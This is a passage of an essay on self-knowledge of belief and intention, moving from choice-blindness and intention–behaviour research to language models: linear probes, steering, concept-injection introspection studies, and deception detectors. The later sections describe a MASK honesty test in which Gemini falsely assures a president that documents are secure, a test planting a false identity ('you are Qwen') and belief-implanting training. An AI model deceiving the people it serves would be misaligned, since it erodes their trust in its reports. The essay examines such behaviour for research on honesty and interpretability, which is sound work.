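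A fairer test compares each person's account of her decisions with the decisions themselves. In *Introspective access to value-based multi-attribute choice processes* (2025), Adam Morris and colleagues had people choose repeatedly between options that differed in several respects and then say how they had chosen. The participants' reports were fairly accurate, and more accurate than informed observers'. So people seem to know something about how they weigh considerations they are aware of, even if they are bad at noticing influences like position.

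Patients with a divided brain provide a more dramatic example of a mistaken explanation. Surgeons sometimes treat severe epilepsy by cutting the corpus callosum, the main connection between the two halves of the brain. In the 1970s Michael Gazzaniga and Joseph LeDoux showed a chicken claw only to the left hemisphere of one such patient and a snowy scene only to his right. The patient then pointed to related pictures, choosing a chicken with his right hand and a shovel with his left. Asked why, he said that the claw went with the chicken and that you need a shovel to clean out the chicken shed. His left hemisphere, which controlled his speech, had seen his hand choose the shovel but had not seen the snowy scene.

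This shows that someone can explain an action fluently and sincerely without access to its cause, so a fluent explanation is poor evidence of such access. It doesn't show how often this happens in other people, because the operation had cut off the speaking half of his brain from information that may be available to it in an intact brain. He also made no mistake about what he had chosen or about any belief he could put into words.

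### Defending an answer one never gave

Experiments on choice blindness seem to show that people can be wrong about their attitudes as well as about causes. Petter Johansson, Lars Hall and colleagues published the original experiment in 2005. Students looked at pairs of photographs of women and chose the more attractive face. The experimenter sometimes used a conjuring trick to hand them the photograph they had rejected, then asked why they had chosen it. According to UCF Pressbooks' *Thinking and Intelligence*, the 120 students noticed only 13% of the swaps at once and mentioned about another 10% later.

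People may not care much which of two strangers' faces they prefer, so Hall, Johansson and Strandberg (2012), in *Lifting the Veil of Morality*, used moral opinions. They asked 160 people in a park to rate their agreement with twelve statements from 1 to 9. When people turned back to the first page to discuss their answers, a slip of paper had come off it, and two of the statements they discussed were now reversed. Someone who had strongly agreed that large-scale government surveillance of email should be forbidden would now appear to have strongly agreed that it should be permitted.

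Participants corrected 47% of the reversals, either at the time or when asked afterwards, but 69% of participants failed to correct at least one. Three raters who did not know the original answers read transcripts of participants defending the answers in front of them. Based on the raters' unanimous judgements, 53% of participants argued for the opposite of their original view at least once. Participants caught more reversals when their original answers were extreme, but they still missed 31% of those at the ends of the scale.

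A person who accepts a reversed answer is mistaken about what she said a few minutes ago. The mistake is understandable, since the answer sheet seems to carry her own marks. She is wrong about her current attitude only if she still holds her original view while defending the opposite one. If she has no settled view, or has just changed her mind, what she says about her present opinion could be true.

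### People who noticed and said nothing

These experiments usually count a swap as unnoticed if the person doesn't object to it. *Restoring sight in choice blindness* (2025) tested this assumption on 64 people, using a computer instead of a conjuring trick. Forty-one chose between colour photographs and 23 chose between women's faces. In eight trials, the computer showed each person the picture they had rejected and asked them to explain choosing it. People objected to a little over half of the swaps. The experimenters later revealed the swaps and showed all the pairs again. Of the swaps they had let pass, people then picked out 83% with photographs but only 29% with faces.

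Of the ten people in the photograph group who never objected to a swap, nine said they had thought the wrong pictures were part of the experiment, and eight said they had made up reasons for the pictures they were shown. People's pupils also widened more when the computer showed them the wrong picture, even on most kinds of trial where they said nothing.

For the photographs, this is strong evidence that people can notice a swap without reporting it. The evidence is weaker for the faces, where people missed most of the unreported swaps even when they knew what to look for. Picking out a swap afterwards also doesn't prove that the person noticed it at the time. She could remember explaining one picture and realise only later that she preferred the other. Her pupils might also widen in response to a mismatch she never became aware of. The study argues that this is unlikely, because nearly everyone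 said afterwards that they had noticed some of the swaps.

Whether people object also depends on the experimenter. *Social cues for experimenter incompetence influence choice blindness* (Marchant, Navarrete and colleagues, 2025) reports three experiments in which people reported more mismatches when the experimenter seemed less reliable. This could mean that people keep quiet out of politeness, or that they trust a competent experimenter's records more than their own memory. Questions asked afterwards can instead overstate how many swaps people noticed, because they give people a chance to claim they weren't fooled. In *Self-Relevance Does Not Moderate Choice Blindness in Adolescents and Children*, adolescents objected to about 10% of swaps at the time, but their detection rate rose to about 55% after the experiment. The true figure is probably between the two.

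Someone who knowingly defends an answer she didn't give is not mistaken about her own mind. For the experiments to count against first-person authority, researchers have to separate people like her from those who believed the answer was their own. Paying people for sincere answers reduced the gap between partisans in surveys. It might help here with people who are only being polite, but not with people who trust the answer sheet.

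### A missed attitude, an unsettled one or a new one

Suppose a voter really was taken in, and has just argued for a tax she opposed ten minutes earlier. A realist can say that she still has a stored belief that the tax is bad, and that her report didn't reflect it. An interpretivist can say that she had no settled opinion, so neither answer was wrong. Someone who takes self-reports to be commitments can say that she took on a new opinion by defending it. All three readings fit what she said, so deciding between them requires finding out what she does next.

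In *False Beliefs and Confabulation Can Lead to Lasting Changes in Political Attitudes*, Strandberg, Sivén and colleagues (2018) surveyed 140 people in Sweden in one experiment and 232 in another. A tablet moved two of each person's answers to the other side of a 100-point scale, and people corrected about half of these changes. They were asked about the same issues again a few minutes later and after about a week. Where people had accepted the altered answer, 73% of their next answers in the first experiment and 67% in the second were on the opposite side from the original answer. After about a week the figures were 41% and 47%, compared with 12% and 17% for answers that had not been altered.

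The comparison exaggerates the effect if people mostly accept changes to opinions they hold weakly. They had been less confident about the altered answers they accepted than about those they corrected, with ratings of 56 and 70 out of 100 in the first experiment. Because the computer chose at random which answers to alter, it is fairer to compare all the altered answers, including the corrected ones, with all the unaltered ones. On this comparison, the altered answers moved about 13 points in the first experiment and 12 in the second when people answered again minutes later. A smaller effect remained after a week, about 5 points in the first experiment and 7 in the second.

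About half the participants had to explain each answer, and the rest only read it out. Among accepted answers, explaining added about 10 points to the immediate shift, as we would expect if defending a view helps to create a commitment to it. However, people who had to explain their answers also corrected more of them, so the two groups' accepted answers may not be comparable. Across all altered answers, explaining made a difference of only about 3 points, which was not statistically significant. People who spent longer defending an accepted answer didn't shift further either. The evidence that giving reasons produces the change is therefore only suggestive.

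A new answer to the same question might also only show that people remember what the tablet displayed and want to be consistent. If they have really changed their minds, the change should spread to questions nobody has altered. Hall, Strandberg and colleagues (2013) tested this in *How the Polls Can Be Both Spot On and Dead Wrong*, during the 2010 Swedish election campaign. They altered 113 people's answers about issues such as petrol tax so that the total favoured the coalition each person opposed, and left another 47 people's answers alone. People corrected only 22% of the altered answers they discussed. Their voting intentions then moved by an average of 16 points on a 100-point scale, compared with 2 in the other group, and 10% of people switched sides.

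The change in voting intention did not appear in Argentina. Rieznik, Moscovich and colleagues (2017), in *A massive experiment on choice blindness in political decisions*, ran a similar trick on 56 people in Buenos Aires in the weeks before a presidential run-off, and none switched candidates. In an online version that 3,106 people completed, participants missed 55% of the reversals. Of those whose answers were altered, 5% changed their voting intention, compared with 3.9% of the others, a difference that could easily be due to chance. People can apparently be sure how they will vote even when their views on a policy are unsettled. Argentine voters were sharply divided at the time, and some told the experimenters that their feelings about the other party ruled out voting for it.

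Rieznik and colleagues also looked for signs of the original opinion in people who accepted the reversal. They rated their confidence in the altered answers at 74 out of 100 on average, compared with 80 for similarly moderate unaltered answers. A realist would expect this if the original opinion was still stored and still having some effect. But some of these people may have noticed the change and let it pass. A dispositionalist can also say that the lower confidence was one of the mixed dispositions that made up their attitude.

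Better measurements could separate the possibilities, provided experimenters first excluded people who had noticed the trick.

| What to measure | If the report missed an existing attitude | If no attitude was settled | If the person took on a new attitude |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| The same question a week later | The original answer returns | Answers vary, even without a reversal | The new answer lasts |
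| Related choices that nobody has discussed, such as which campaign to give money to | They follow the original answer | They depend on how the choice is presented | They follow the new answer |
| Speed and confidence in giving the new answer | Slower and less sure than for unaltered answers | Slow and unsure for unaltered answers too | Hesitant at first, then as quick and sure as for unaltered answers |
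| Reaction to learning of the trick | Readily returns to the original answer | Either answer seems acceptable | Defends the new answer or consciously gives it up |

The evidence so far fits a mixture of these readings. More than half of the altered answers that people accepted in the Swedish experiments were back on their original side within a week, which suggests that something of the earlier opinion survived. This could be a stored belief, or the friends, newspapers and habits that first led the person to the opinion. The answers that stayed on the new side fit a new attitude better. The claim that people had no settled opinions is the weakest general account, because unaltered answers hardly moved on average. It may still be right about some people and some issues, and a dispositionalist would expect many of these to be in-between cases.

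### When people do what they say they will do

All these experiments were designed to catch people making mistakes. Studies of how well ordinary self-reports predict behaviour have produced much more favourable results. In *Intention–Behavior Relations* (2002), Paschal Sheeran combined earlier reviews covering 422 studies and about 82,000 people. The average correlation between what people said they intended and what they later did was 0.53, so intentions accounted for about 28% of the variation in behaviour. That is a strong relationship by the standards of psychology, but it still allows for many cases like Ann's, in which someone doesn't act on a stated intention.

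Most of the failures were by people who intended to act and did not. In the studies Sheeran examined more closely, on matters such as exercise and cancer screening, typically 47% of people who intended to act did not, whereas only 7% of those who did not intend to act did so anyway. If resigning is similar, "I don't intend to resign" is a much better guide to what Ann will do than "I intend to resign". Some of the people who didn't act had forgotten, changed their minds or found the clinic closed, so the 47% figure doesn't mean that nearly half of those who reported an intention were wrong about having one.

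A correlation doesn't show how people arrive at their reports. Someone who exercises every week can predict from her past behaviour that she will exercise next week, and her sister could make the same prediction. *Does Changing Behavioral Intentions Engender Behavior Change?* (Webb and Sheeran, 2006) reviews 47 experiments that succeeded in changing people's stated intentions. On average, intentions changed by 0.66 standard deviations and behaviour by 0.36. This is fairly good evidence that whatever people report as an intention affects what they do, although the treatments might also have changed behaviour in other ways. The result supports realism about inner causes, but gives no reason to think that an intention is a stored sentence.

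Reporting an intention can also make people more likely to carry it out. Chantelle Wood and colleagues (2016) combined 116 tests in which researchers asked some people whether they intended or expected to do something and didn't ask others. Asking made people slightly more likely to do it, with an effect of about 0.24 standard deviations. On a commitment view, people who have said they will do something feel bound to do it. The question might also have reminded them. An experimenter could separate these explanations by giving another group a reminder without asking for an answer.

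Choice blindness is compatible with the success of self-reports in everyday conditions. Hall and colleagues thought pollsters' figures missed how easily voters could change their minds, but those pollsters were generally good at predicting election results. Most voters aren't tricked the way participants in choice blindness experiments are. A report can accurately predict what someone will do in ordinary circumstances without reliably predicting how she would respond to a clever challenge.

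### How much weight a report deserves

People's reports of what they think or plan generally deserve more weight than their explanations of why. An explanation deserves more weight if the person has made many similar decisions, can say which considerations counted, and predicts her own choices better than an observer does. Nisbett and Wilson found some accuracy in studies of clinicians and stockbrokers, but noted that these professionals might have been reciting rules they had learned. Such an explanation can still be useful, since people often follow the rules they were taught.

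Confidence about a particular issue is some evidence that a reported attitude is settled. General claims about oneself are less useful. In the Swedish election study, people who called themselves politically engaged were no better than others at noticing altered answers. In *Forming Attitudes That Predict Future Behavior* (2006), a review of 128 experimental conditions, Laura Glasman and Dolores Albarracín found that attitudes predicted behaviour better when they were stable, when they came easily to mind, and when people had direct experience of the subject. So a nurse's opinion of night shifts deserves more weight than the same opinion from someone who has never worked one.

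An investigator who wants to know what someone already thinks should ask before showing her any record of her earlier answers or asking her to defend them, because either could change her answer. The investigator should also make it easy for her to object, and ask again after a delay without reminding her of her first answer. If the answer has changed, the investigator should not assume that the later one is right and the earlier one was an error, since she may have changed her mind for good reasons in between.

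When someone reports an intention, asking for details helps. Ann's sister could ask when Ann will hand in her notice and what she will live on afterwards. If Ann already has answers, she probably had the intention before the conversation. If she works them out on the spot, she may be forming the intention as she speaks. Her sister then learns less about what Ann intended that morning, but perhaps more about what she will do next.

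## Language models: beliefs that can be looked for inside, and reports that can be tested

A language model is a neural network that reads a text and computes how probable each possible next word is. It works in layers, each of which passes a long list of numbers, called activations, to the next. Researchers can record these numbers, change them, and run the same conversation again from the same starting point. This lets them do something like removing an intention to see what the model would say without it, which nobody can do with Ann's intention to resign. Ann's sister can question her repeatedly, but each question may change what Ann thinks.

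Realists and non-realists about belief have both begun to argue about language models. Realists can look inside a model for the kind of state they take belief to be, and anyone who doubts self-reports can check a model's reports against a state that a researcher put in it.

### Belief with an asterisk

On Schwitzgebel's account, believing involves conscious experience as well as behaviour, so whether a language model believes that Paris is the capital of France depends partly on whether it is conscious. He expects people to disagree about that for a long time. They will still need a way to say what a system is likely to do, so he defines a substitute, belief*, that leaves experience out. A language model has the belief* that P if, roughly:

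- it consistently gives P, or something equivalent, when someone asks about P directly;
- it often gives P when P bears on some other question;
- it rarely denies P, denies what plainly follows from P, or writes things that would suggest ignorance of P;
- when P and its other beliefs* plainly imply Q, and Q matters to what it is about to write, it commonly writes Q or enters a state that makes it more likely to write Q later;
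- these dispositions are fairly stable unless someone presents evidence against P.

In March 2025 Schwitzgebel asked Claude 3.7 Sonnet which element is two places to the right of manganese in the periodic table. It answered iron, then listed the elements in order and changed its answer to cobalt. ChatGPT 4.5 sometimes ranked waffles above eggs and sometimes below them. He concluded that these models had no beliefs* on such matters, though they came much closer with common knowledge such as the capital of France. Even for common knowledge, he cites Ganapini, Sokol and Chawla's *Do LLMs Have Beliefs?* (2026) as a reason for caution. Models have improved a great deal since his tests, so his examples are poor evidence about present ones, but the conditions still apply.

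A model that had only memorised the answer to one question would meet the first condition and fail the second and fourth. Block's conversation machine might meet all five, which a representationalist will consider a serious fault in the conditions. Schwitzgebel can reply that the asterisk avoids claiming that such a machine believes anything. He also predicts that people will soon stop pronouncing it. Suppose someone moves a patient's pills while a nursing robot is out of the room, and the robot goes to the old drawer and asks whether anybody has moved them. Its colleagues will say it thought the pills were there. Schwitzgebel is probably right about how people will talk, but that doesn't show that the robot has what people have when they believe something.

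### An agent that keeps notes

In *AI Wellbeing*, Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini (2025) argue that some artificial systems have beliefs in the full sense on nearly every leading theory. Their main example is the language agent, a program that combines a language model with files recording the agent's observations and goals. In 2023, Park and colleagues put a group of these agents in a simulated town called Smallville. The program stored each agent's observations as English sentences, then used the language model to pick out the relevant ones and plan the agent's day from them. One agent began with the goal of planning a Valentine's Day party. It met every other resident, invited them and asked what they would like to do there.

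An interpretivist can say that this agent wanted to hold a party, because little else explains why it had all those conversations. A dispositionalist who counts only behaviour and reasoning can say the same. Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini think Fodor would have to agree, since the sentences in the file have meanings, affect what the agent does and let us predict what it will do. They say the agent has a language of thought, which is English.

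The argument is good. The file does what the screen in Stich's skull would do if its sentences had effects, and Toon's metaphor of an inner note is literally true of the agent. Realists could also delete "the bridge is closed" from the file and see whether the detours, the warnings and the inferences all stop together, which is an experiment they can't run on Ann. If the sentence stayed in the file but the program failed to retrieve it, the agent would be much like Ann on the morning she forgot the email.

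However, the agent also relies on a lot of information that isn't in the file, such as that a party needs guests and that guests need to know the date. It gets this from the language model, which doesn't store it as a sentence that could be deleted. So the argument supports the claim that the agent's notes contain stored beliefs, but leaves open whether the language model has any.

Some theories of belief also give reasons to doubt that language agents have beliefs. A psychofunctionalist might say that a language agent works too differently from a human mind for any of its states to play the role of belief. On Schwitzgebel's view, an agent without experiences is at best an in-between case of a believer.

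### Reading activations with a probe

Settling what the language model itself believes would require reading its attitudes from its internal workings. Chalmers (2025), in *Propositional Interpretability in Artificial Intelligence*, proposes this as a research programme. Its long-term goal is a "thought log", a running record of the most relevant things a system believes, wants and supposes.

Chalmers points out that finding active concepts doesn't show which proposition a system represents. If the concepts *kill* and *humans* are both active, the system could be representing an instruction to kill humans or an instruction not to. Finding a whole proposition doesn't show the system's attitude to it, because a system that represents a group of people as unsuccessful might be representing this as a fact, a goal or a supposition. He also expects a network's active judgements to be in its activations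 and its inactive beliefs to be in its weights. A researcher who reads only activations would therefore miss most of what the model believes, just as someone who recorded Ann's conscious thoughts one morning would miss most of what she believes.

The most common tool for this work is the linear probe. Suppose researchers have a few thousand sentences, some true and some false. They run each one through the model and record the activations at one layer as a list of numbers, **h**. They then look for a list of weights, **w**, and a constant, *b*, that make

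*p* = 1 / (1 + e^−(**w**·**h** + *b*))

close to 1 for the true sentences and close to 0 for the false ones. Here **w**·**h** means multiplying each activation by its weight and adding up the results. Finally, they test the probe on sentences it hasn't been fitted to.

The final test is essential because a linear probe on a layer with *d* activations can almost always separate *d* + 1 sentences into any two groups. With 5,000 activations, it could fit labels assigned to 5,000 sentences by coin toss. That probe would do no better than chance on new sentences, whereas one that had found something connected with truth should still succeed.

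But even a probe that succeeds on new sentences shows only that the activations contain the information. A pattern in the activations might correlate with truth without affecting anything the model writes. *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (2026) describes another problem, that a complicated probe may compute something the model never does, and recommends judging accuracy together with the probe's complexity and the training data it needs. A probe's failure is also hard to interpret, because a model may hold information in a form that no linear probe can read.

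*Large Language Models Develop Belief State Geometry In-Context* (2026) is a well-controlled study that uses sequences from 40 machines that move between hidden states and print a symbol at each step. An observer who knows a machine's rules can work out how probable each hidden state is, given the symbols so far, and researchers call this set of probabilities a belief state. At each layer, the researchers fitted a probe on 1,000 positions in a sequence and tested it on 4,000 others. The paper reports that probes could recover the belief states, and did so much better than they recovered shuffled or random ones.

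The model might instead track only the probabilities of the next symbol. The researchers therefore calculated how much information each machine's belief states contained beyond those probabilities, and the probes' advantage over this simpler explanation rose and fell with that amount. For one machine, no linear probe could have distinguished the two explanations. This is good evidence about what information the activations hold, but a belief state of this kind needn't be what Fodor or Ryle would have called a belief.

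### From decodable to used

Early attempts to find ordinary beliefs with probes had mixed results. In *Still no Lie Detector for LLMs*, Levinstein and Herrmann tested some of these methods on LLaMA 30b, a 2023 model, and found that probes trained on plain statements often failed on their negations. A probe that marks both "Paris is in France" and "Paris is not in France" as true isn't measuring belief, though it may be responding to the subject matter.

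In *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs* (2024), the same two philosophers, Herrmann and Levinstein, then proposed four standards for calling an inner representation belief-like. It should be accurate where we would expect the model to be right. It should be coherent; for instance, the probabilities for a statement and its negation should add up to about 1. It should be uniform across subjects, and the model should use it to produce its answers.

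Researchers test for use by steering. They replace the activations **h** with **h** + α**v**, where **v** is the direction the probe has found and α sets the size of the shift, and see whether the model's behaviour changes. Mendozza and Søgaard (2026), in *LLM Beliefs Are in Their Heads*, applied all four standards to newer models. Large models did well on accuracy, and steering reliably changed their subsequent behaviour. Probes trained on varied material found directions that worked across subjects, but coherence was only moderate.

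For a representationalist, the steering result matters most, because it shows that the model uses the information the probe found. However, a direction that separates true sentences from false ones in general is more like whatever puts a sentence in the belief box than like the belief that Paris is in France. To find a particular belief, researchers would have to change the model's statements, plans and inferences about Paris without changing those about Lyon. Changing its answers to direct questions would not be enough, since steering could make a model produce a false answer that plays no part in its plans or inferences.

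A dispositionalist can accept all of this and treat the probe as a way to predict what the model would do in untested situations. Friedman and Duede (2026), in *Interpretability Propositional and Mechanistic Needs Behavior*, go further and argue that work on a model's internals should be grounded in severe tests of its behaviour in many contexts. That seems right at present even for a realist, because researchers usually choose the sentences used to fit a probe on the assumption that the model believes the true ones.

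### Gemini, told that it is Qwen

This assumption causes trouble when researchers try to detect lies. A lie detector needs examples in which a model says something it believes to be false, so the researchers have to know what the model believes. Smith, Chughtai and Nanda (2025) argue in *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* that this is often unclear.

One example comes from MASK, a set of tests for measuring honesty in language models. The instructions cast the model as a Secret Service agent guarding classified documents under the White House, after a breach that nobody else knows about. The President then asks whether the documents are secure. Gemini 2.5 Pro assured him that they were, and described its own rigid posture and racing pulse. Under MASK's scoring, this reply is dishonest, but the physical details suggest that Gemini was writing fiction, and writing a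 character who lies is not lying. When the researchers asked Gemini what job the person who wrote such instructions probably had, it often named AI safety research.

In another test, Smith and colleagues told Gemini that it was Qwen, a model made by a different company. Gemini then said "I am Qwen", and it was very hard to get it to drop the claim. After most of the MASK stories, however, telling it to stop role-playing was enough to make it identify itself as Gemini again. Telling it to *pretend* to be Qwen didn't have the same effect as telling it that it *was* Qwen. Smith and colleagues conclude that telling Gemini it was Qwen probably changed what it believed about itself, rather than making it lie.

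They reach this conclusion by explicitly taking Dennett's intentional stance, and the conclusion is reasonable on that approach. A representationalist would want to know whether something in the model still represented it as Gemini and was affecting its other answers. A dispositionalist might say the model has different dispositions in different conversations, and see no need to choose one of them as its real belief. The last condition for belief* doesn't help much, because it is unclear whether "You are Qwen" is evidence for the model to weigh or an instruction to follow.

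Interpreters also have less evidence about language models than about people or animals. We can often infer what an animal believes from what it does because we know that it wants food and safety, but researchers disagree about what, if anything, a language model wants. When someone says one thing and does another, we usually give some weight to what they do. A model that only converses produces nothing but text, so when it contradicts itself, the two statements may be the only evidence. Smith and colleagues suggest studying models that take actions, such as editing files, though it is often harder to tell why these models act as they do.

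Researchers can try to implant a false belief in a model by training it on many documents about a world in which the claim is true. They still have to determine whether the model has acquired the belief, using the same tests they would use on any other belief. Smith and colleagues cite work by Slocum and colleagues (2025) in which this training worked only some of the time and was more likely to fail for less plausible claims. When it works, it provides some evidence against the argument of Ramsey and colleagues that networks like these have no separate beliefs, particularly if the model's other answers stay the same.

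### Injecting a concept

Instead of trying to find out what a model already believes, researchers can put something into its activations and ask whether it notices. Lindsey (2026), in *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models*, did this with models made by Anthropic, where he works. He wanted to know whether a model could describe its internal state in a way that met four criteria:

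- **Accuracy.** The description is true.
- **Grounding.** The description depends causally on the state, so that a different state would have led to a different description.
- **Internality.** The model doesn't work out the state by reading what it has already written.
- **Metacognitive representation.** The model registers that it is in the state before or while describing it, instead of just having an impulse to say a word.

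Lindsey got a pattern for "bread" by recording the activations just before the model answered "Tell me about bread" and subtracting the average for other words. He then told the model that he could inject thoughts into its network and would do so on half the trials, and asked it to say whether it detected one and what it was about. On the injection trials, he added the pattern to the activations as the model read the question and answered it. Another model judged the answers. An answer counted as a success if it was coherent, reported an injected thought before mentioning the word, and named the right concept.

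Claude Opus 4.1, one of the two best performers, succeeded on about 20% of trials when Lindsey used the best layer and strength. It never reported an injected thought in 100 trials without one, so we can be fairly confident that its true false-alarm rate is below about 3%. If injections happen half the time, a successful report then raises the probability of an injection from 0.5 to at least 0.87. A trial without a successful report lowers it only to about 0.45, so a positive result is much stronger evidence than a negative one, as with the brain scans of unresponsive patients.

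If the injection was too weak, the model usually reported nothing unusual. If it was too strong, the model talked about the concept without mentioning anything odd, or wrote nonsense. In one trial the injected concept was "ocean", and the model denied detecting a thought but added that the ocean remained calm.

Accuracy is easy to check because the researcher knows what he injected, and comparing trials with and without an injection tests for grounding. Requiring the model to report the thought before naming it helps test for internality. The fourth criterion is harder to test, because a model that has an impulse to say "bread" might answer "I'm thinking about bread" without recognising anything about itself. Answering "Yes, I detect an injected thought" seems to require some further step, from having the impulse to recognising that something is unusual. Lindsey regards this as indirect evidence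 and says he hasn't shown that the model has the required representation.

In a related experiment that bears more directly on intention, Lindsey replaced the model's reply with an out-of-place word, such as "bread", and then asked whether it had meant to say it. Normally the model said it was an accident. When he injected the "bread" pattern into the activations before the reply, the model tended to accept the word as its own and explain why it had said it. This resembles choice blindness, except that the experimenter planted the evidence inside the model. The model's claim about its intention was grounded in an earlier internal state, but Lindsey had chosen the word, so grounding is not enough to make a report true.

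### Other ways to get a "yes"

In *Tests of LLM introspection need to rule out causal bypassing*, Morris and Plunkett describe a problem for any experiment that changes a model's internal state and checks whether its report changes to match. If it does, the state might have caused the report, but the intervention might instead have caused both separately. For example, training a model to take risks might also teach it to say "I am risk-seeking". It would then keep saying so even if it stopped seeking risks.

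On this view, naming the injected concept is weak evidence of introspection, because injecting "bread" makes a model more likely to say "bread" whether or not it has noticed anything. Saying that an injection has occurred is much better evidence, because the "bread" pattern is unrelated to the concept of injection. Morris and Plunkett originally thought this part of Lindsey's experiment ruled out bypassing, but added after a reader's comment that it might not.

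An injection might make the model more likely to say yes to any question. Lindsey checked this with unrelated questions whose correct answer was no, and found no increase in yes answers. Lederman and Mahowald (2026), in *Emergent Introspection in AI is Content-Agnostic*, used questions closer to the original. They injected 821 concepts into two large open models, Qwen3-235B and Llama 3.1 405B, and sometimes asked whether a *different* model had received an injection. At many layers, the models said yes about the other model as often as about themselves. Even at one of the better settings, Qwen said it felt as though it had hands in 29% of trials, and agreed in 16% that Donald Trump was injecting thoughts into a cow. It said yes to the original question more often than to any of these, so Lederman and Mahowald think some real detection remains.

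In an earlier version of their paper, they explained the answers about other models partly by probability matching: the injection makes the prompt look improbable, and the model infers that something has happened, much as an outside reader might. They now say that this analysis was incomplete. The hypothesis still matters because a model that worked this way would be interpreting evidence, not detecting its own state.

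Qwen reported an injection in up to 54% of coherent trials, depending on the layer, but named the right concept in at most 14%. Of its 4,733 specific wrong guesses, 75% were "apple", which was also Llama's most common wrong guess. If the models had partial access to the injected concept, we would expect wrong guesses related to it, such as "river" for "ocean". Lederman and Mahowald conclude that the models detect that something is unusual and then make up what it is, and they compare this with Nisbett and Wilson's account of how people explain their own behavior.

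Two further results support them. Making the model say the concept word before the question helped it name the concept much more than it helped it detect the injection. Correct naming dropped sharply when the injection stopped before the model began to answer.

This is evidence against these models having anything like the Monitoring Mechanism that Nichols and Stich propose for people. That mechanism copies a representation, so it should provide a thought's content as well as its presence. But "content-agnostic" detection doesn't respond equally to every disturbance. When Lindsey injected random patterns, they had to be much stronger before Opus 4.1 detected any, and even then it detected only 9 in 100. The models seem to respond to meaningful patterns without being able to identify which one is present.

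### Between the injection and the answer

*Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* (Macar and colleagues, 2026) traces how an injection leads to a report in Gemma3-27B, an open model. It found that features in the later layers push the model towards answering no by default. Features in earlier layers respond to injections and suppress those later features, which allows the model to say yes. Naming the injected concept depends on largely different parts of the model, which is consistent with Lederman and Mahowald's results.

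*A Mechanistic Study of Language Model Introspection* (Zou, Sun and colleagues, 2026) found a similar division with a different test. The researchers injected a concept at one of ten labelled words in a prompt, or at none, and the model had to give that word's label or answer "none". A general tendency to say yes wouldn't help the model choose between ten places, and the researchers scored only the first word of its answer, so it couldn't learn anything from its own output. Across six sets of labels, three models chose the right place on 44%, 54% and 66% of injection trials, compared with 10% for guessing among the ten. Random patterns of the same size produced results below chance.

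They then copied the outputs of small groups of components from one run into another. Changing one group affected whether the model reported an injection, and changing another affected which place it reported. This is fairly strong evidence that the report depends on the injected state through identifiable steps. The success rates somewhat overstate the models' ability, because the researchers used only the concepts that had worked best in preliminary trials. False alarms were also common in some versions. With the digits in shuffled order, the Llama model correctly answered "none" on only 13% of trials without an injection.

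A model can also register an injection internally but answer that there was none. In *Latent Introspection*, Pearson-Vogel, Vanek and colleagues (2026) injected concepts only while a model was processing the first part of a conversation, and asked about them afterwards. The probability that it would answer yes was 0.3% after an injection and 0.2% without one. But in some of the later layers the model was leaning strongly towards yes, and the last few layers reversed this. When they added a document explaining how a model might detect an injection, the probability of a yes rose to 39.9% after an injection and 0.8% without one.

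The effect didn't generalize to Llama-3.3-70B, where the same kind of document reduced accuracy from 75% to 38%, which is worse than guessing. The first model also did about as well when the researchers wrongly told it that they had retrained it, so its answers didn't seem to depend on what kind of change they had made. Because the results are this sensitive to wording, a single "no" from a language model is very weak evidence about what is going on inside it.

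### Could an outsider do as well?

First-person authority also suggests testing whether a model's reports about itself are better than an outsider's guesses. Not every definition of introspection requires a model to pass this test. *Skepticism about Introspection in LLMs* discusses a definition by Comsa and Shanahan, on which a self-report is introspective if it accurately describes an internal state and a causal process links the two. Suppose a model's settings make its word choice unusually random, and the model reports this after inferring it from a strange poem it wrote. Its report seems to meet the definition, but anyone who read the poem could infer the same thing.

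Song and colleagues (2025) therefore argue for a stricter definition, on which a model introspects only if it learns about its own states more reliably than an outsider could with no more computation. In another 2025 study, Song and colleagues used grammar to test for this privileged access. A language model assigns probabilities to sentences, and these show fairly directly which sentences it treats as grammatical. The researchers asked models which sentences were grammatical and checked whether each model's answers matched its own probabilities better than they matched those of a very similar model. The answers were often correct, but the researchers found no sign that they matched the model's own probabilities more closely.

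Nisbett and Wilson similarly compared people who gave reasons for their judgements with observers. Comparing a model with a near-twin is stricter, because the near-twin has almost all the same information except what is peculiar to that model.

Other tests have found better evidence that models have privileged access to their own states. Lederman and Mahowald cite work by Binder and colleagues in which a model predicted its own behaviour more accurately than a different model trained on records of that behaviour. In the experiment with ten labelled words, the text was the same wherever the injection was, so someone who read only the text could do no better than guess. The models clearly had some information that such a reader lacked. These results are compatible with Song and colleagues' grammar study if models have privileged access to some states but not others, which is also the most plausible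 view about people.

### Why a report of "bread" is not a report of a belief

To attribute a belief to a model, one needs a proposition, such as that the bread is stale, and a reason to say that the model takes it to be true rather than just supposing it or wondering about it. Injecting the concept *bread* provides neither. Even a perfect score would show only that a model can report which concepts are active, and Chalmers's example of *kill* and *humans* shows how much that leaves out.

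A more fundamental difference is that a model can report a belief correctly without detecting any internal state. Evans noticed that someone who is asked whether they believe there will be a war thinks about war, not about themselves. Similarly, a language model asked whether it believes that Paris is the capital of France can work out the capital of France and put "I believe that" in front of the answer. It will usually be right about its belief. Injected concepts are useful to experimenters because the model can't work out what they are from facts about the world. For that reason, success at detecting them is poor evidence about how a model reports its beliefs, and failure doesn't show that such reports are inaccurate.

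In a better test, researchers would train a belief into a model, check that it affected the model's plans and inferences, then suppress it by steering and ask the model what it believes. If the plans changed but the report didn't, the report would come from a memorised sentence, as Morris and Plunkett fear. If both changed, the report would depend on whatever guides the plans, although the model might still have answered by thinking about the subject rather than detecting its belief. To show that it had detected a belief, the researchers would need a case like Moran's woman in therapy, in which the model correctly reported a belief that it rejected when it considered the question.

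A positive result on that test would mean different things on different readings. A representationalist could say that the model had a stored belief and some access to it. A dispositionalist would treat the accurate report as one more part of the pattern, useful mainly for predicting the rest. On Schwitzgebel's version, it would support only belief* unless the model also had experiences. An interpretivist would have better grounds for relying on the model's self-reports when its statements conflicted. Someone who thinks of self-reports as commitments would ask whether the model later stands by what it said, which it can hardly do if the next conversation starts with no record of this one. Posłajko could accept that the model has beliefs and ask whether it has anything interesting in common with other believers.

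### Training a model on what it says

Companies train language models by rewarding some answers and penalising others, which shapes what the models say far more directly than people shape what others say. If the reward depends on a report's content and not on whether it is true, the report becomes worse evidence.

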